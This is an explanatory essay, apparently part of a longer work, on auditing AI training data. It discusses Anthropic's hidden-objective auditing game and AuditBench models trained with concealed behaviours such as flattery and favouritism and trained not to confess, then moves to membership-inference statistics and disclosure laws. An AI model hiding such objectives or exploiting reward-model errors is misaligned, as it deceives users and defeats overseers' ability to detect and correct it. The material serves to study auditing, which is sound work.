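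Team 4 noticed plenty of odd behaviour. For example, the model's ratings of its own sycophancy averaged 8.5 out of 10. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many explanations to consider. For instance, it couldn't rule out that the model had been trained directly to do each odd thing. Someone with the data could have checked for examples of every quirk and found that some quirks had none.

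Teams 3 and 4 make the fairest comparison. Team 3 never used the model's internals in practice, so the main difference in access was the data. But Team 4 also had different people, none of them from Anthropic, and there were only four teams. Anthropic's public summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. Team 4 could in principle have won, since the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask about it.

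### How far data search explains the result

Reading the data at random would have been a poor strategy. The main file held 4.5 million passages, and only one in 10,000 concerned the invented errors. An auditor who read 3,000 passages would have had a 26% chance of seeing at least one of these, and would then have had to recognise that something like a cheerful article about chocolate in fusion cooking was relevant.

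After the game, Marks and colleagues tried keyword searches and semantic searches, which rank documents by similarity of meaning. Searching worked far better, at least with the right query.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword "AI model" | 1 in 2 documents found was a fake one |
| Keyword "reward hack" | 1 in 7 |
| Keyword "concerning behavior" | 1 in 27 |
| Keywords "movie" and "recommend" | Fewer than 1 in 400 |
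| Semantic search for Team 1's sentence | A fake document came 20th |
| Semantic search for "Recommending popular movies" | A fake document came 32nd |
| Semantic search for an example of the odd behaviour | Usually failed |

The semantic search used a small separate model, not the one under audit. Typing the same sentence into a search tool would have worked about as well, so Team 1's quick win didn't depend on seeing inside the audited model. This is good evidence that access to the data explains most of the difference between winning and losing.

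But searching the training data worked only if auditors already had a hint of what to look for. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe and searched for similar text would have found only recipes. The sparse autoencoder was more useful here, because the features active during such a recipe included one about reward models' errors. Auditors still relied on the data with this method, because they learn what a feature means by looking at the training text that activates it.

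Marks and colleagues also used software to group the documents by meaning and name each group. With 200 groups, none stood out. With 1,000, one was named "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences", which is close to the answer. They don't think this alone would have been enough to win, although a patient auditor could read a thousand names in a few hours and wouldn't need a hint.

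The game also made data search look more effective than it would be in most real cases, because the fake documents stated the secret directly. No document in the training data of OpenAI's models stated that a reward favoured goblins, and none of OLMo 2's crude stories states that a formatting instruction makes a harmful request acceptable. When a cause is spread over thousands of examples, a keyword search may find nothing useful, and an auditor needs comparisons like OpenAI's or a ranking like Goodfire's.

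AI agents have since replayed the game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for searching the data and examining the model's internals won 13% of the time. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Semantic search and the interpretability tools mattered most for winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

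The data are no longer strictly necessary, however. Agents given Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' written descriptions of activations could win without the data, though they needed the model's activations, which Team 4 didn't have. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as agents with other tools. Dubach adds that with the data, an ordinary keyword search finds the same problem in seconds.

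### AuditBench and auditing without training data

A single game with one secret can't show how well auditors do in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models further not to confess.

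Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools, none of which searched the training data. The investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
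| Also have the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Also write the beginning of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Another AI model wrote the varied prompts in the second, third and fourth rows. The honesty tool made things worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

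These results support the view that auditors should concentrate on behaviour. Without the training data, an investigator running on a fairly small AI model found the hidden behaviour more than half the time with the best tool. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess out of ten counted as a success, and a real auditor would have to check all ten.

The most successful tools also worked partly by recovering something like the training data from the model. Having the model continue plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, but helped much less with the others. When one model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training examples. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

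The models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing were much harder to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a future model with a real hidden fault would be more like these models or the easier ones.

Newer tools have raised some of the scores. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned, with a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports scores of 83% to 91% with a better honesty tool, but only on the models trained on documents, where having the model continue plain text had already reached 83% to 87%.

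Other methods avoid the training data but need something else. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and its error rates are still unknown. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) works without anyone naming the behaviour, but the auditor needs a clean reference model to compare with the suspect one.

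AuditBench tests whether an investigator can say what a model does, not why it does it. A guess of "it flatters users" counts as a success even if the investigator has no idea whether the flattery came from documents, conversations or a reward. OpenAI already knew that its model kept mentioning goblins when it began searching for the cause.

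## Can outsiders audit data they are not shown?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer trained a model on a particular text, but a data audit requires access to the dataset itself. Auditors need that access to take random samples, check labels and see which groups of people are missing, and the leading AI developers keep their training data secret. Researchers can trace the sources of public datasets through papers and licences. For a commercial chatbot, they have to test the model for traces of its training data or rely on what the law makes the developer disclose.

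Suppose a tenants' charity has published 100 advice guides and suspects that a company trained a chatbot on them, but the company won't say whether it did.

### Why familiar text is easier to predict

Membership inference means estimating from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually follow in the training text, so the model usually predicts that text a little better than similar text it never trained on. The usual summary is perplexity:

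perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(wₜ))

L is the number of tokens, and p(wₜ) is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity suggests that the model may have trained on the text.

But some text is easy to predict even if a model never trained on it. Almost any model can finish "contact your local council for more" without having seen the charity's guides. A guide full of unusual street names might have high perplexity even if the company trained on it ten times. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tried perplexity on scientific papers and got an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

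The charity can control false alarms by comparing its guides with similar texts that the company can't have used, such as unpublished drafts. It scores each text so that higher means more like training data, then calculates

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high as the guide) / (number of comparison texts + 1)

If only one of 99 drafts scores at least as high as the guide, p is 2/100, or 0.02. If the company didn't use the guide, and the guide is otherwise like the drafts, its rank among the 100 texts is random, so a p-value of 0.02 or lower would occur at most 2% of the time. This is true even if the score is a poor measure of whether a text was used, though a poor measure will miss more of the texts that the company did use.

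It is hard to ensure that the guides are otherwise like the drafts. If the drafts discuss a new housing law and the old guides don't, the model may predict the guides better for that reason alone. One of the four case studies by Niu and colleagues has this weakness. It uses excerpts from 165 books and counts the 105 published by 2021 as probable training data and the 60 published in 2023 as unseen. A test could do well on these books partly by detecting which ones are older.

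### From one passage to a hundred guides

A long document may leave traces of only a few passages, perhaps because other websites quoted them. Niu and colleagues' November 2026 framework therefore starts with passages and works up to larger units of text.

1. Split each document into passages and calculate several measures for each one. Besides perplexity, these include the average log-probability of the passage's least predictable tokens.
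2. Combine the measures into one score, using a logistic regression fitted to documents already known to be inside or outside the training data.
3. Turn each passage's score into a p-value by comparing it with passages from unseen documents.
4. Combine the passages' p-values into a score for the document.
5. Compare that score with the scores of other unseen documents, which gives a p-value for the whole document.

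The fourth step uses the Cauchy combination:

T = (1/J) × Σ cot(π × pⱼ)

J is the number of passages and pⱼ is the p-value of each. The cotangent is zero when p is 0.5 and becomes very large as p approaches zero. Suppose a guide has eight passages, seven with a p-value of 0.5 and one with 0.001. The seven add nothing, the eighth adds about 318, and T is about 40, which is high. A plain average of the p-values would be 0.44, and nobody would look twice at the guide. (A passage with a p-value of 0.999 would add −318 and cancel the evidence, so the method isn't immune to bad luck. It also caps extreme values.)

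At a 1% false alarm rate, the Cauchy combination identified 15.6% of the scientific papers that were in the training data, compared with 7.4% for averaging the evidence. The Cauchy combination had a slightly lower AUC (0.755 against 0.760), but an auditor who is about to accuse a company probably cares more about avoiding false alarms.

The charity may only want to know whether the company used its guides at all. For this, the framework compares all the guides' scores with those of the unseen documents, after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1:

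energy = 2 × E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|

Here U and U′ are the scores of two guides picked at random, V and V′ are the scores of two unseen documents picked the same way, and E means the average. If two guides score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unseen documents score 0.5 and 0.7, the average difference between the groups is 0.4. Within each group it is 0.1, counting each score's zero difference from itself, so the energy is 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The auditor then shuffles the documents between the groups many times and recalculates the energy each time. If very few shuffles give an energy as high as the original grouping did, the groups differ by more than chance would explain. The test responds to any difference, so the charity should also check that its guides look more like training data than the unseen documents do.

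Identifying which individual guides the company used is harder. As with any rare flaw, if the company used only a few of the documents tested, most of the documents flagged could be ones it never used.

Niu and colleagues deal with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of false accusations on the final list. The auditor chooses a limit q, sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, and finds the largest rank r for which

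p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ (r/m) × q

Every document up to that rank goes on the list. With five guides and a limit of 10%, the cut-offs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.075 and 0.40, the fourth is below its cut-off, so the first four guides go on the list, even though the third is above its cut-off.

The charity would also need plenty of unseen documents. With 99 of them, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. At a limit of 10%, the cut-off doesn't reach 0.01 until the tenth rank, so the charity could name either ten or more of its 100 guides or none, however strong the evidence about one of them.

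### Results on papers, web text and medical advice

The book study looked only at individual books. In the other three studies, Niu and colleagues also tested collections of 30 to 100 documents. The last two columns of the table are for collections in which half the documents came from the training data.

| Data | Stage of training | AUC | Collections flagged | Training documents named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
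| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 0.755 | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| AI-written educational text | Fine-tuning | 0.848 | 97% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning | 0.970 | 100% | about 75% |

The framework was therefore much better at showing that somebody had used part of a collection than at identifying which part. Even when every paper in a collection came from the training data, it identified only 11% to 13% of them. If the charity's guides behaved like these papers, the charity might prove that the company had used its work but be able to identify only about a dozen of the guides used. If a test identified no guides at all, that would be very weak evidence that the company hadn't used any.

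Detection was easier after fine-tuning, probably because of repetition. The model was trained on the educational texts ten times and the medical records twice, whereas a developer may use most pre-training text only once or a few times.

The rate of false accusations averaged below the 10% limit in these main tests. But when Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set mostly with long answers, the rate exceeded the limit for collections in which only a tenth of the records came from the training data. The model, the records under test and the scores were unchanged. Length is easy to measure and match, but a charity could easily overlook subtler differences between its guides and its drafts.

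The framework also requires much cooperation. The auditor needs the probability of each token, which commercial services often withhold, and some documents whose status is already known. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply such documents. To audit fine-tuning, the auditor must also be able to query the model as it was before fine-tuning. These conditions are realistic for a fine-tuned open model, but much less so for a leading company's chatbot.

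### When the model reveals only its words

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for contamination, meaning that a benchmark or other collection was in the training data. The test doesn't need the model's probabilities. The auditor gives the model the start of a text and asks for the next token, then asks again after adding extracts from similar texts in the same collection. The extracts usually help the model predict the token if the collection is new to it, but tend to interfere if it has memorised the text.

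Each position counts as +1 if the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if they do the opposite, and 0 if nothing changes. With μ as the average of the non-zero results,

score = (1 − μ)/2

which is just the share of changes for the worse. In a patent text from one small model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

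Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing every token would waste most of the auditor's money. Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per text, chosen from words the text shares with the extracts. This takes at most 3,200 requests for 100 texts.

On 11 open models with known training data, the test separated seen collections from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. Three other methods that use only the model's words scored between 0.56 and 0.73. For most of the models, further training to make them helpful barely affected the result. But most of the unseen collections were newer than the seen ones, and many were of a different kind, so some of this success may come from those differences. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a change of subject alone wouldn't explain why helpful extracts make predictions worse.

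The test then failed on all five commercial models it was tried on. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as chatbots instead of continuing the text, so the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU, a set of exam questions that has been widely available online for years, scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models.

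Lau and colleagues think capable models predict common text so well that the extracts can barely change their predictions. If so, the test will get weaker as models improve. The test also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's answer, which some companies no longer allow. The five audits cost at most $133 in total, so outsiders can afford to run them.

### What the charity still wouldn't know

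Even a perfect membership inference test would show only whether a particular text was in the training data. The charity could learn that the company used its guides, but to test any other text it would need a copy. It couldn't find out what else was in the data, how many of the answers were wrong, or whether disabled tenants hardly appeared, which are the questions data audits are meant to answer. The investigators in Anthropic's auditing game won by searching the training data for documents they had never seen, and membership inference doesn't allow that.

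A positive result can also be ambiguous. If newspapers quoted a guide at length, the model may have learned the words from them rather than from the charity's website. Lau and colleagues accept that this kind of evidence alone can't prove that a company trained on specific data. But it could give the charity grounds to demand the company's records, which a court can order the company to hand over.

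### Disclosure rules in the EU, California and China

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission began enforcing the duty in August 2026. It can check whether a developer has published a proper summary, but the Act doesn't require it to check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

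The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, come closer to requiring a data audit. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people. Regulators can demand full access to the datasets, but the public can't, and most developers will assess their own compliance first. None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

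California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system made public since January 2022, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The law lists 12 kinds of information to include, such as the sources of the data and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. A legal update on Mondaq adds that developers must post the summary before release and revise it after any substantial change to the system. Systems used only for security, national airspace or defence are exempt.

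Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and sets up no way to check compliance. Private lawsuits may partly make up for this, and FKKS's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* advises businesses to get their notices in order for that reason.

In China, the police inspect companies directly. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published findings from a year of inspecting registered AI models and services. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*. One leading developer had relied entirely on suppliers to vet and train its data labellers.

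That figure is hard to interpret. The bureau didn't say how many companies it had inspected or name any of them, and it announced no penalties. The published findings also don't make clear whether inspectors read the data or mainly the paperwork, or what counted as a problem, so the 60% could include both a company with one missing record and a company that stole half its data.

The bureau told companies to keep records that let inspectors trace where data came from and that explain how the company used the data, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). It also warned that registering a model is required to enter the market but doesn't prove that the model is secure. If a company can't show that it followed its own written rules, inspectors may treat those rules as evidence of bad management.

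| Rule | Who sees what | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary for general-purpose models | Anyone can read a summary | The Commission, but not work by work |
| EU duties for high-risk systems (postponed) | Regulators can see the datasets | Usually the developer first, then regulators |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone can read a high-level summary | Nobody by default, though courts might |
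| China's inspections | Police inspect companies, and the public sees overall findings | The police |

Chinese officials appear to have the most direct access to training data, but access doesn't determine what they look for. In July 2024 China's internet regulator sent auditors to ByteDance, Alibaba and two AI start-ups to review training data and safety processes. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* says the aim was to check that the models embodied "core values of socialism". A dataset could pass that audit because its developer had removed accurate reports about the government. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) explains that the same regulator has also been acting against training data that infringe copyright, privacy or consent, which are criteria that auditors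 elsewhere would recognise.

### What developers have published so far

In its Californian disclosure, OpenAI says its data come from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labellers and users. The tenants' charity would learn nothing about its guides from this. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the early disclosures as vague and ineffective. Copyright holders can't tell from them whether a company used their work, and nobody could use them to compare how different datasets might affect particular groups.

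Model Republic's blog post *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* similarly argues that Anthropic's disclosure obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law. Its author is fairly sympathetic to AI companies on copyright, and also thinks AB 2013 demands precision about some things that hardly matter, such as dates.

Outsiders who doubt OpenAI's data summary can't check it, because they can't get the data. Supporters of these laws have compared such summaries to the nutrition facts on food packaging, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), but anyone who doubts the label on a box of cereal can buy the box and send it to a laboratory.

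Orr's main criticism, published in October 2026, is that even a detailed list of contents would leave out the decisions that produced them. For example, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run software that collects web pages, and outsiders don't know how it chooses which pages to visit first. Research on such software suggests these choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language websites from established institutions. A summary that lists the source as "public web pages" leaves these choices out. Orr adds that documentation usually presents a messy series of judgement calls as a tidy story, so readers can't see where somebody could have objected.

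The filters described earlier, which removed writing by the people they were meant to protect, support this point. But reasons are even harder to verify than contents. A company could write a thoughtful account of why it chose its sources, and an outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had considered those reasons at the time. The charity mainly wants to know whether its guides are in the data, and a searchable list would show this without any explanation of the company's choices. Orr's proposal would therefore be most useful alongside access to the data, or at least to records the company made while building the dataset.

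### Reasons for keeping data secret

Developers most often argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Choosing and mixing data takes a lot of work, and a rival could copy a published recipe without doing that work. xAI sued over AB 2013, arguing that the US Constitution forbids the state to take its trade secrets in this way or to force it to speak. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing, according to Orr. Disclosures as general as OpenAI's can't help a rival much, but a full list of sources and proportions might.

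Privacy is a better reason not to publish the data themselves. CommonPool probably contains well over 100,000 real people's résumés, and a developer who released a similar collection would spread such personal information further. Security is another reason, because an attacker who knew exactly which websites a company collects from, and when, would know where to plant harmful text. LAION couldn't publish its list of links to abuse images because people could have used it to find them.

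Orr notes that copyright lawsuits also encourage companies to say as little as possible. This explains why their disclosures are vague but doesn't justify it, because the disclosures are supposed to inform the people suing, among others.

These arguments are mostly against publication and are much weaker against a confidential inspection. An auditor could search the files on the company's computers, draw a random sample of 3,000 items, and publish only the error rates. The charity could submit its 100 guides and receive a list of matches. The EU's rules for high-risk systems already entitle regulators to this kind of access, though few regulators have staff who could use it well.

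The auditor would still have to trust that the company had shown them the right files. Membership inference could help, because the auditor would have the documents and could ask the company for token probabilities. If the model predicted a sample of the files no better than similar documents it had not been trained on, the company would need to explain why. But a company could also show real training files and leave out a folder of pirated books. To detect the omission, the auditor would need the logs that the company's computers kept during training, and a reason to believe that nobody had edited them.
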